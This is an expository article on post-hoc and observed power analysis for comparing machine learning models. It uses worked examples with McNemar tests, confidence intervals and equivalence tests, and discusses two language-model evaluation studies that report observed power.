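# Post-hoc power analysis in machine learning evaluation: observed power, simulation and the bootstrap

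## Statistical power when two models are compared

Post-hoc power analysis means calculating a study's statistical power after collecting the data. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real difference of a stated size exists. In machine learning, the study is usually an evaluation in which researchers run two models on a test set, a collection of questions or other items with a rule for scoring the answers, and compare the average scores. If the new model scores two points higher but the difference is not significant, the researchers may calculate power to find out whether the test set was large enough to show a real difference. Whether this helps depends on the effect size they choose, meaning the assumed size of the true difference between the models. The same test has more power against a difference of five points than against a difference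 of one.

### A test set as a sample of items

In most evaluations, researchers want to know which model would do better on other questions of the same kind, so they need an assumption that links the items in the test set to items outside it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. Benchmark builders seldom draw questions at random from such a population, so the assumption is partly a convenience. Without it, though, the gap between two models on a given set of items is a fixed quantity and a hypothesis test has no purpose, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) points out. Researchers who care only about the particular items in a test set can just count the correct answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) allows for such cases, for example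 a driving exam whose questions are public.

If the test items are treated as a sample, scores are noisy even when the models answer with no randomness. In Wang's illustration, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across draws of 100 questions, so chance alone will often produce a gap of two. Larger test sets reduce this noise but don't eliminate it. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise.

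The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary between random draws of test items. For accuracy it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A model that solves half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The formula assumes that items are independent, and it can greatly understate the standard error when they are not. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller adjusted for this grouping.

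### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two models have the same average score over the whole population of items. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test are true. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes it is true (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

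Researchers call a result significant when the p-value is no larger than the significance level, a threshold they set in advance, usually at 5%. Two nearly equal p-values can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Kotawala compared two language models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. The models differed by 0.46 points. One standard version of the significance test gave p = 0.049 and a more exact version gave p = 0.054, so whether the difference counted as significant depended on the software default.

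A test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is a significant result when the models do not differ, and the significance level sets how often this happens over many tests. A type II error is a non-significant result when the models do differ. Power is one minus the probability of a type II error. These are long-run rates for a procedure, so power of 90% does not mean that a particular non-significant result has only a 10% chance of being mistaken. A non-significant result also does not by itself show that two models are equal.

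A confidence interval gives more information than the verdict of a significance test. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference and contains the true differences that a 5% test would not reject. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true difference in 95% of evaluations. In Miller's example with two invented models, one trails the other by 3.1 points on HumanEval, with an interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a deficit of seven points, which is too large to call a tie.

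### Paired scores and discordant items

Two models usually answer the same items, so a paired comparison can use the difference between their scores on each item. The variance of that difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The same questions tend to be hard for different models, which makes the covariance positive and the standard error smaller. According to Wang, two typical models near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by 8 points in a paired one. Across 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

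When each answer is simply right or wrong, only the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, help show which model is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, compares the number that only model A got right with the number that only model B got right. The standard error of the accuracy difference is approximately √(discordant share/n), where n is the total number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, includes a comparison on 200 questions in which one method alone was right 18 times and the other alone 17 times. The 35 discordant items are 17.5% of the total, so the standard error is √(0.175/200), or about 3.0 percentage points.

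A test on items alone does not capture the variation that comes from training. Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its score, and in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error on a 1,000-item benchmark. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that a larger test set does not reduce it.

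### What sets the power of a comparison

A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference scatters around the true difference Δ, and the standard error SE describes the width of that scatter. The chance of landing beyond the threshold is therefore

power ≈ Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula ignores significant results in the wrong direction, which make up less than 0.1% of cases when power is 80%.

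If the true difference is 1.96 standard errors, the formula gives a power of Φ(0), or 50%. Researchers conventionally want 80%, and since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, that requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design would detect with the chosen power. In the video comparison it is 8.3 points. A true difference of about 5.8 points, the smallest observed difference that would be significant there, would give a significant result only half the time.

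*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates power with two dialogue systems. Suppose that 65% of people prefer system B, and a study asks a sample of people which system they prefer. The null hypothesis is an even split, so the true preference is 15 points above it. With 100 people, the standard error under an even split is 5 points and the formula gives a power of 85%. With 25 people, the standard error doubles to 10 points and power drops to 32%. The paper gives these figures as over 80% and about 30%.

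In the small study of 25 people, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant result in its favour, so every such result overstates the true 65%. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. This is one reason a significant result does not prove that the study had high power.

Power depends on the true difference, the variance of the scores, the sample size and the significance level. The variance and the sample size determine SE, and the significance level determines the 1.96. In an example from the appendix of *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, the two disagree on 10% of items, and the test set has 500 items. The first row below is this example, and each later row changes one or two of the inputs to show how much they matter. The powers come from the formula.

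| Items | True difference | Discordant share | Significance level | SE | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 points | 10% | 5% | 1.4 points | 29% |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 10% | 5% | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 500 | 4 points | 10% | 5% | 1.4 points | 81% |
| 500 | 2 points | 2.5% | 5% | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 2,000 | 2 points | 10% | 1% | 0.7 points | 60% |

Card and colleagues simulated the first two cases by generating many artificial test sets and counting how many gave a significant result. They estimated power at about 25% and nearly 80%, respectively. The formula slightly overestimates power for the small test set.

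Doubling the true difference raises power as much as quadrupling the number of items, so a researcher who assumes an effect twice the true size will plan a test set a quarter of the necessary size. Evaluators often have the most control over the variance. Language models can give a different answer each time to the same question, and averaging several answers removes part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Researchers who correct for making many comparisons use a stricter significance level. For the 40 comparisons in Kotawala's study, the strictest common correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplies the necessary number of items by about 2.1.

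A raw effect size is in the units of the score, such as accuracy points. A standardised effect size, such as Cohen's d, is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation. For paired scores, *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, uses the standard deviation of the per-item differences. With that choice, Δ/SE equals d√n, and the minimum detectable d at 80% power is 2.80/√n, or 0.28 for 100 items.

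This is convenient, but d hides the size of the raw difference. The 2-point improvement in the table corresponds to a d of 0.06 when the models disagree on 10% of items and 0.13 when they disagree on 2.5%, although users would gain the same two points either way. Lenth (2001), in *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination*, objects to planning for a "medium" d because a standardised target fixes the sample size regardless of how much the raw difference matters.

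### Prospective, post-hoc and observed power

Researchers compute prospective power before the evaluation to choose the size of the test set. They state the smallest difference they care about, estimate the variance from earlier data and solve for the number of questions. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions.

Post-hoc power is the power researchers compute after the data are in, whatever effect size they assume. The assumed effect may come from earlier papers or from a judgement about what difference would matter in practice. Observed power is the special case that Hoenig and Heisey (2001) describe as the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if the observed effect and variability were the true values. It is a transformation of the p-value, so it adds no information to it. Post-hoc power at an independently chosen effect size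 does add information, because it measures how sensitive the comparison was to a difference of that size. However, Lenth warns against using it to argue that a non-significant difference must be small, since that argument can conflict with the confidence interval.

Papers use the terms "post hoc power", "retrospective power" and "observed power" inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues treat "retrospective or post-hoc" as a single term and include simulations that take their effect size from earlier studies. Lenth uses "retrospective power" both for observed power and for power at an effect of scientific interest. Faul, Erdfelder and colleagues (2007), who wrote the power program G\*Power 3, use "post hoc" for power at an effect that the user specifies and "retrospective" for power at the effect observed in the sample. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) equates post hoc power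 with observed power and condemns it. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the "post-hoc power analysis" is a list of minimum detectable effects, which can be calculated without an observed difference.

In a 2007 note on the confusion, O'Keefe recommended dropping all of these labels. Researchers who report a power figure should state and justify the values used to calculate it, including the effect size.

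## Why observed power repeats the p-value: a comparison on 1,000 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Only model A is right on 60 of them, only model B is right on 45, and on the other 895 both are right or both are wrong. A leads by 15 questions, or 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test divides this lead by the square root of the number of discordant questions, those that only one model got right. This gives z = 15/√105 = 1.46 and a p-value of 0.14, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

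The researchers who built A suspect that the test set was too small to show a real improvement. To check, they compute power, taking the observed difference of 1.5 points as the true difference. The standard error is √(0.105/1,000), or 1.02 points, and the formula Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96) gives a power of 31%. They report that the comparison was underpowered and that A may well be better.

Researchers in many fields have argued this way, often because someone asked them to. Hoenig and Heisey, in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after the fact. Two of those journals asked authors for such calculations when a result was not significant. The statistics package SPSS supplied observed power along with its test results. A post on the World Bank's blog *Development Impact* warns researchers who are asked for these calculations that the results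 can be very misleading.

A may be better, and the test set may be too small, but the observed power of 31% is not evidence for either. Anyone who knows that the p-value was 0.14 can calculate the 31% without knowing the scores or the number of questions.

### Deriving observed power from the p-value

Hoenig and Heisey prove this for a one-sided Z test, which tests for a difference in one direction only, here that A is better than B. The test statistic Z is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If δ is the true difference divided by the same standard error, Z follows a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation 1.

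Write Zp for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 0.05, Zp is 1.645. The test gives a p-value of p or smaller exactly when Z is at least Zp, and the probability of this is

Pr(p-value ≤ p) = 1 − Φ(Zp − δ)

If the null hypothesis is true, δ is 0 and this expression gives a probability of 1 − Φ(Zp), which equals p. If there is a true difference δ and p equals the significance level α, the probability is the power of the test, 1 − Φ(Zα − δ).

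To get observed power, researchers put the observed statistic in the place of the unknown δ. When the p-value came out as p, the observed statistic was Zp itself, so

observed power = 1 − Φ(Zα − Zp)

The researchers fixed α before the test, and Zp depends only on the p-value, so the number of questions, the variance of the scores and the size of the gap affect observed power only through the p-value. For models A and B, the one-sided p-value is 0.07 and Zp is 1.46, so observed power is 1 − Φ(1.645 − 1.46), or 43%.

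In a two-sided test a significant result can fall on either side of zero, so the formula has a second term. If z is the size of the observed statistic, ignoring its sign, then at the 5% level

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p/2, so the p-value again determines the observed power. For A and B the first term is 0.31 and the second is 0.0003. The table gives the observed power for other p-values. Its last column shows the gap that would produce each p-value on the 1,000 questions if the models still disagreed on 105 of them.

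| Two-sided p-value | z | Observed power | Gap on the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.7 points |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.3 points |
| 0.14 | 1.46 | 0.31 | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.0 points |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.73 | 2.6 points |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 3.4 points |

Simulations show the same relationship. In a 2014 blog post, Lakens plotted observed power against the p-value for 10,000 simulated studies with a true power of about 50% and another 10,000 with about 90%. Both sets fell on the same curve, but the higher-powered studies had more points at the end with small p-values.

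Since the number of questions drops out, observed power cannot show whether a test set was large enough. Suppose a second evaluation has 100,000 questions, and model A alone is right on 5,325 and model B alone on 5,175, so A leads by 0.15 points. The test statistic is 150/√10,500 = 1.46, the p-value is 0.14 and observed power is 31%, all the same as before. Researchers who relied on observed power would call this evaluation underpowered too, although it had an 83% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 points.

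Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, gives a medical example of two trial results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. The results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast events such as strokes occur in two groups of patients, with 1 meaning no difference. The first ratio is 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the second is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. The first interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, while the second almost rules out any difference that matters.

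### Where the conversion needs more than the p-value

The table applies to tests whose statistic is normally distributed with a known standard error. When researchers estimate the variance from a small sample and use a t test, converting a p-value to observed power also depends on the degrees of freedom, which increase with sample size. At p = 0.05, a t test on two groups of ten has an observed power of about 51%, and this approaches 50% as the groups grow. For a paired t test on 1,000 questions, the difference from the table is negligible. Within any one design, the p-value still determines observed power. The University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* shows this with 2,000 simulated t tests on groups of ten, whose p-values and observed powers all fall on one curve.

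In an example from the same tutorial, the p-value and the observed power come from slightly different tests. The example compares the success rates of two groups of 40, and the software reports a p-value of 0.26 and an observed power of 0.27. The two-sided formula converts a p-value of 0.26 to a power of 0.20, a discrepancy the tutorial doesn't mention. It arises because the software applied a continuity correction, an adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers, to the p-value but not to the power. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.18, which converts to a power of 0.27. Similarly, a continuity-corrected McNemar test on A and B gives a p-value of 0.17 instead of 0.14, so a paper could report a p-value and an observed power that don't quite match the table.

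The rule that p = 0.05 means 50% power also has exceptions. Several authors had asserted that a non-significant result always has observed power below 50%, but Hoenig and Heisey point out that in a two-sided Z test the second term pushes observed power at p = 0.05 slightly above 50%. More importantly, the rule relies on the statistic having a symmetric distribution, so that if the true difference equals the observed one, a repeat of the study has an even chance of giving a larger statistic. With a skewed distribution the chance need not be even, and Hoenig and Heisey note that observed power at p = 0.05 can then be arbitrarily high. Comparisons of average scores on large test sets are close enough to normal for the 50% rule to hold.

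### The power approach paradox

Some researchers use observed power to argue for the null hypothesis. They reason that a powerful test would have found a difference if there were one, so a non-significant result with high power is good evidence that the models are equal.

If model A alone were right on 54 questions and model B alone on 51, the lead would be only 3 questions, the p-value 0.77 and observed power 6%. The original 60–45 split has a lower p-value, so it is stronger evidence against a tie. But its observed power is 31%, so the reasoning above would treat it as better evidence of a tie than the 54–51 split. This contradiction arises because, among non-significant results, those with higher observed power have lower p-values. Hoenig and Heisey call it the power approach paradox.

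If the two models tied exactly, the p-value would be 1 and observed power would be 5%, its lowest possible value, so an exact tie makes a study look weakest. A non-significant result in a two-sided Z test can never have an observed power much above 50%. Non-significant results therefore never come with high observed power, and nearly everyone who gets one can write that the study was underpowered.

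### How far observed power strays from true power

Observed power is also usually a poor estimate of the comparison's true power, because the observed gap is too noisy.

Suppose the true gap between A and B is 2.87 points, which gives the 1,000-question comparison a true power of 80%. The observed z then has a mean of 2.80 and a standard deviation of 1, so 95% of such evaluations would give a z between 0.84 and 4.76. Over that range, the observed gap runs from 0.9 to 4.9 points and observed power from 13% to above 99%. One evaluation in five would be non-significant, with an observed power below 50%.

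A general version of this calculation explains why a bigger test set does not help. For a one-sided Z test,

observed power = Φ(Φ⁻¹(true power) + ε)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and ε is a standard normal error. The sample size does not appear. A bigger test set raises the true power against a given gap, but two comparisons with the same true power have the same spread of observed power, whether they use 100 questions or 100,000.

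Yuan and Maxwell (2005), in *On the Post Hoc Power in Testing Mean Differences*, studied this distribution with algebra and simulation. When the population variance is known, it depends only on the true power. If the true power is 50%, observed power is uniformly distributed, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero and Φ(ε) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A researcher is then as likely to get 5% as 95%. When the true power is near 0 or 1, the distribution is highly skewed. Yuan and Maxwell conclude that observed power is almost always a biased estimate, that the bias can go in either direction, and that the estimate is not useful when the true power is small.

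The bias is the smaller part of the problem. The Replication Index blog post *An Introduction to Observed Power based on Yuan and Maxwell (2005)*, which is more sympathetic to observed power, reports that the bias is zero at a true power of 50% and never exceeds 9 percentage points. Observed power is too high on average when the true power is below 50% and too low when it is above. At a true power of 80%, observed power averages 72%. The post also argues that an observed power of 99% or more strongly suggests that the true power was high. This is fair, since a study with a true power of 50% would reach 99% only one time in a hundred. However, an observed power of 99% requires a p-value of about 0.00002, and a reader can draw the same conclusion from that p-value. A separate defence of post-hoc power is based on averaging over many studies, which reduces the noise.

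Selecting significant results makes observed power a worse estimate of true power. *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size* (Gelman, 2018), a letter published in *Annals of Surgery* in January 2019, responds to a proposal that medical reporting guidelines require authors to disclose power at the observed effect size. Gelman supports the aim of conveying uncertainty but objects that observed effects in such studies are noisy and can lead to drastic overestimates of power, especially in studies that happen to reach significance. On the 1,000 questions, if A's true lead were 1 point, the comparison would have a true power of 16%, but any significant result would exaggerate the gap (Type M error) and have an observed power of at least 50%.

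Gelman objects to the source of the effect size. In a blog post about the letter, he wrote that estimating power after collecting the data is fine if the researcher uses "a scientifically grounded assumed effect size".

### Power at a gap chosen from outside the data

Hoenig and Heisey go further than Gelman and object to any power calculation meant to interpret a null result, even if the effect size comes from outside the study. In one common form, researchers find the difference that the study would have detected with, say, 90% power, and treat it as an upper bound on the true difference. In another, they choose a difference that would matter in practice and compute the power to detect it.

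Suppose that users of A and B would care about a gap of 3 points. The comparison had 83% power to detect a gap of that size, but its nonsignificant result does not show that the true gap is smaller. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 points, so it includes 3. The observed gap of 1.5 points is as far from 3 as it is from zero, so a test of the hypothesis that the true gap is 3 points would also give a p-value of 0.14. A researcher who does not rule out a tie at this p-value cannot rule out a 3-point gap either.

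The argument from power fails here because it uses only the fact that the observed gap was below the significance threshold of 2.0 points, not how far below. A gap of −1 point would have been much better evidence against a 3-point lead than a gap of 1.5 points, but the power to detect that lead would have been 83% in both cases. In Hoenig and Heisey's more extreme example, a sample mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 is just short of significance. Its 95% interval reaches 4.01 and so includes a true mean of 4, although the power to detect that mean was 97.4%.

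Hoenig and Heisey also argue that the power approach paradox returns in this setting. Suppose a second pair of models has the same 1.5-point lead on 1,000 questions but disagrees more often, with one model alone right on 158 questions and the other alone right on 143. The standard error rises to 1.73 points and the p-value to 0.39, while the power to detect a 3-point gap falls from 83% to 41%. By the power argument, the first pair provides stronger evidence of a tie because its comparison had more power. But the first pair also has the lower p-value, which Hoenig and Heisey read as stronger evidence against a tie, so they call the power argument's conclusion nonsensical.

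Their last objection is to using the power argument as a rule for declaring two things equivalent. More data should make it easier to establish that two models are practically equivalent, but this rule makes it harder. The rule requires a non-significant difference and high power against some difference that matters. With 10.5% disagreement, a difference is non-significant if the observed gap is at most 2.0 points on 1,000 questions, or at most 0.2 points on 100,000. Two models that differ by half a point on 100,000 questions would therefore fail the rule, even though the data would show precisely that the gap is small.

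### Mayo's reply

The philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts the criticism of observed power, which she calls "shpower" to distinguish it from ordinary power. In the book chapter *How Not to Corrupt Power* (2019), she argues that Hoenig and Heisey wrongly extend the criticism to ordinary power at a stated difference. If a test had a high chance of detecting a gap of 3 points and the result was not significant, this is some evidence that the gap is no more than 3 points, but not that it is zero.

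Mayo uses this distinction to answer the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who showed that a non-significant result can favour the alternative over the null hypothesis even when power is high. On the 1,000 questions, for example, any observed gap between 1.5 and 2.0 points would be non-significant but closer to 3 points than to zero. Mayo accepts this but doesn't see it as a problem, because a power analysis supports only an upper limit on the gap.

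Mayo gives a similar answer on the paradox in *U-Phil* (2012), a post on her blog Error Statistics that considers two studies with the same observed mean of 1.4 and standard errors of 1 and 2. In the comments she writes that the conclusion Hoenig and Heisey call nonsensical is correct. The two pairs of models show why this is plausible. The interval ends at 3.5 points for the first pair and 4.9 points for the second, so the first comparison limits the size of A's lead more tightly. The p-value is for the hypothesis that the gap is exactly zero, and it can be lower in the comparison with the tighter limit.

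Gherardi (2024), in *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, also accepts the result on observed power but doubts the argument against detectable differences. Because p-values are uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, Gherardi argues that anyone who has accepted the null should not read meaning into whether the p-value was 0.14 or 0.39. On this view, the detectable difference is a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a null result, although a confidence interval is a better one.

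Mayo's reply leaves the 3-point gap inside the interval, but the conflict comes mostly from different error rates. With 83% power, a true gap of 3 points would still give a non-significant result 17% of the time, so a researcher who rules out 3 points on this basis accepts that risk of error. A 95% interval excludes a gap at its upper end only if the risk is below 2.5%. The two methods agree when they use the same standard. A gap must be at least 3.92 standard errors, or 4.0 points, for the comparison to have 97.5% power against it, and a gap that large lies outside the 95% interval after any non-significant result. The power against Hoenig and Heisey's value of 4 is 97.4%, just below that threshold.

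The main weakness of ordinary power after an experiment is that it doesn't use the observed result. Mayo prefers a measure she calls severity, which replaces the significance threshold with that result. If A's true lead were 3 points, the chance of an observed lead above 1.5 points would be 93%, compared with an ordinary power of 83%, which doesn't take the observed 1.5 points into account.

Mayo acknowledges that severity and confidence intervals use the same arithmetic, but she still disputes that intervals make power analysis superfluous. In another of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, a one-sided test with a sample mean of 1.4 and a standard error of 1 has 95% power against a true mean of 3.29, while the 95% upper confidence bound is tighter, at 3.04. Mayo replies that the interval matching this test has only a lower end, at −0.25, so Hoenig and Heisey need a further principle to justify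 looking at the upper bound. This objection matters less for comparisons of language models, which usually use two-sided tests and intervals. Mayo also complains that an interval at a single confidence level treats all the values inside it alike, which researchers can address by reporting intervals at more than one level.

Power at a stated gap is most useful to a reader who lacks the scores. If a paper reports only that two models did not differ significantly on 1,000 questions, a reader who can guess the rate of disagreement can work out which gaps the comparison would probably have detected. Similarly, Lakens's 2014 post recommended that authors replace observed power with the probability of a significant result given an expected or small effect. A later reply under the post recommends equivalence testing instead.

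### Confidence intervals and equivalence tests

Hoenig and Heisey mainly recommend asking which true differences the data support. For A and B, the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with a tie, a slight advantage for B, or a lead for A that many users would notice. The researchers can report that A scored 1.5 points higher and that the test set was too small to show whether this lead is real. They can justify the second statement by the width of the interval, but not by the observed power of 31%. In the imagined evaluation on 100,000 questions, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.35 points, so the researchers can report that any lead is less than half a point.

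Researchers sometimes want to show that two models are practically the same, for instance to call a compressed language model "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-significant McNemar test does not support this claim. Its preregistration rules out the inference and uses an equivalence test instead.

An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference that the researchers consider unimportant. The most common version uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 3 points, one tests the hypothesis that A trails by 3 points or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that A leads by 3 points or more. If the researchers can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This reverses the burden of proof, since noise now makes it harder to conclude that the models are equivalent. Researchers can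 reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

For A and B, the test against a 3-point deficit gives z = (1.5 + 3)/1.02 = 4.39 and passes. The test against a 3-point lead gives z = (3 − 1.5)/1.02 = 1.46 and a one-sided p-value of 0.07, so it fails. This p-value is one minus Mayo's 93%. The 90% interval, from −0.2 to 3.2 points, extends just beyond the 3-point margin. With a margin of 2 points, the p-value rises to 0.31. The imagined evaluation on 100,000 questions passes even with a margin of half a point.

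Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes of running both a significance test and an equivalence test. The models can be significantly different, statistically equivalent, both, or neither. A and B are neither, an outcome Lakens calls undetermined. Observed power cannot distinguish this outcome from equivalence without a significant difference, because both are null results.

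A comparison can also be both significant and equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models did equally well in both languages, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. On 900 matched puzzles per model, McNemar tests found a difference for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test. Whether 4.8 points is negligible depends on the margin, which matched the tolerance the benchmark used for its difficulty levels.

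The margin plays the same role as the assumed effect size in a power calculation, so researchers have to justify it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what result would change a decision, or whether the field has a standard range. Drug regulators, for example, treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measured levels falls between 0.80 and 1.25. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins, and ask them to state and defend their choice openly.

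When a field has no agreed margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. With 1,000 questions and 10.5% disagreement, an equivalence test has 80% power for a margin of 3.0 points, assuming the models are truly equal. This rule is practical, but it makes the margin depend on the number of questions. A lab with 250 questions would get a margin of 6 points and could call two models equivalent when its users would easily notice the difference.

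*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest equivalence margin the data support instead of choosing one. This margin is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 3.2 points for A and B. Readers may treat the models as equivalent if they can tolerate a gap of 4 points, but not if they can tolerate only 2.

The researchers would need a larger test set to determine whether the models differ by as much as 2 points. Lakens's formula gives about 2,250 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models are truly equal, assuming they still disagree on 10.5% of items. An ordinary test would need about 2,060 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. Both calculations use the 2-point margin, not the observed gap of 1.5 points.

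## Two language-model studies that report power at the observed effect

Two recent papers on language models still report observed power in their supplements, and both give enough other detail for a reader to check what it adds.

### A simulated forum and a real one

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely language models can imitate an online community. The researchers copied the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, and filled it with agents all running on the same language model. The agents shared links, wrote comments and read each other's posts for 30 simulated days. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

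For each measure of activity, they calculated 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and the real forum, and noted whether the intervals overlapped. Their supplement adds a power analysis at the matching significance level of 1%. For each measure, it lists the observed power of a two-sample test and Cohen's d, calculated here as the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups.

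The paper gives no p-values for these comparisons, but d and the group sizes determine them. With 30 simulations and 30 real periods, the t statistic is d × √15, with 58 degrees of freedom. The table lists six of the paper's measures with the resulting p-values.

| Measure | Simulation | Real forum | d | p-value | Reported power | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users | 610 | 591 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.02 | Yes |
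| Root posts | 593 | 569 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | 0.66 | 0.013 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.79 | No |
| Mean toxicity | 0.143 | 0.119 | 1.33 | < 0.001 | 0.99 | No |
| Average thread length | 2.53 | 2.25 | 1.68 | < 0.001 | > 0.99 | No |

Daily active users is the row with a power near one half, because its p-value of 0.013 is close to the 1% significance level used here. At a 5% level, the same data would have been significant and the observed power would have been 71%.

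The supplement ends by contrasting the measures whose intervals overlap with those whose intervals don't, and concludes that the second group shows "moderate-to-large effects with high power, indicating systematic divergences". The intervals are good evidence that the simulation differs from the forum on these measures. The high observed power adds no evidence, and it is a poor estimate of the true power. For comments, the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, and the test's power over that range goes from about 12% to above 99%.

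More usefully, the same supplement reports that with 30 simulations, 30 real periods and a 1% significance level, the study had 80% power to detect a d of about 0.91 and 90% power to detect a d of about 1.02. These values don't depend on any observed difference, so the researchers could have calculated them before running the simulations.

Multiplying the minimum detectable effect of 0.91 by the pooled standard deviations gives about 96 root posts, 111 unique users or 6 daily active users. Each is between 17% and 20% of the real forum's average. The test would often miss smaller differences. For example, if the simulation truly produced 53 (9%) more root posts than the forum, the test would detect this only about a quarter of the time.

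This supports the cautious reading in the main text, where Tomašević and colleagues treat overlapping intervals as agreement on a coarse scale, not close equivalence, and cite the power analysis to explain why smaller differences are hard to detect. The minimum detectable effect can justify that caution, but it can't show how close the simulation came to the forum on a particular measure. For daily active users, the 99% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 9 users, so it includes gaps larger than the minimum detectable effect of 6. Showing that they are close would take an equivalence test with a defensible margin.

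Running more simulations alone would do little to make the comparison of daily active users more precise, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the real forum. The number of daily active users had a standard deviation of 9.8 across periods of the real forum but only 1.4 across simulations, so running the simulation 300 times would reduce the standard error of the difference by only about 1%. The standardised d of 0.91 does not show this because it combines the two standard deviations into one. A t test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of 0.016 instead of 0.013.

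### Four language models as judges of counselling

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked whether language models score counselling sessions the way human experts do. They used 18 Japanese-language sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. The three counsellors were GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction, GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt, and Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt. Each counselled the same six types of client.

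Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions, and each session received 8 to 10 ratings. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each rated every session three times. All of them used five scales, each from 1 to 5. One scale, "softening sustain talk", measures how well the counsellor responds when a client argues against changing. All four models gave higher scores than the experts on this scale and on overall quality.

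The researchers did not calculate a sample size beforehand because the number of sessions was already fixed. After the analysis they computed observed power for individual comparisons, ran equivalence tests, and estimated the power of their main tests by simulation. They present all three as descriptive diagnostics and do not base any conclusions on them.

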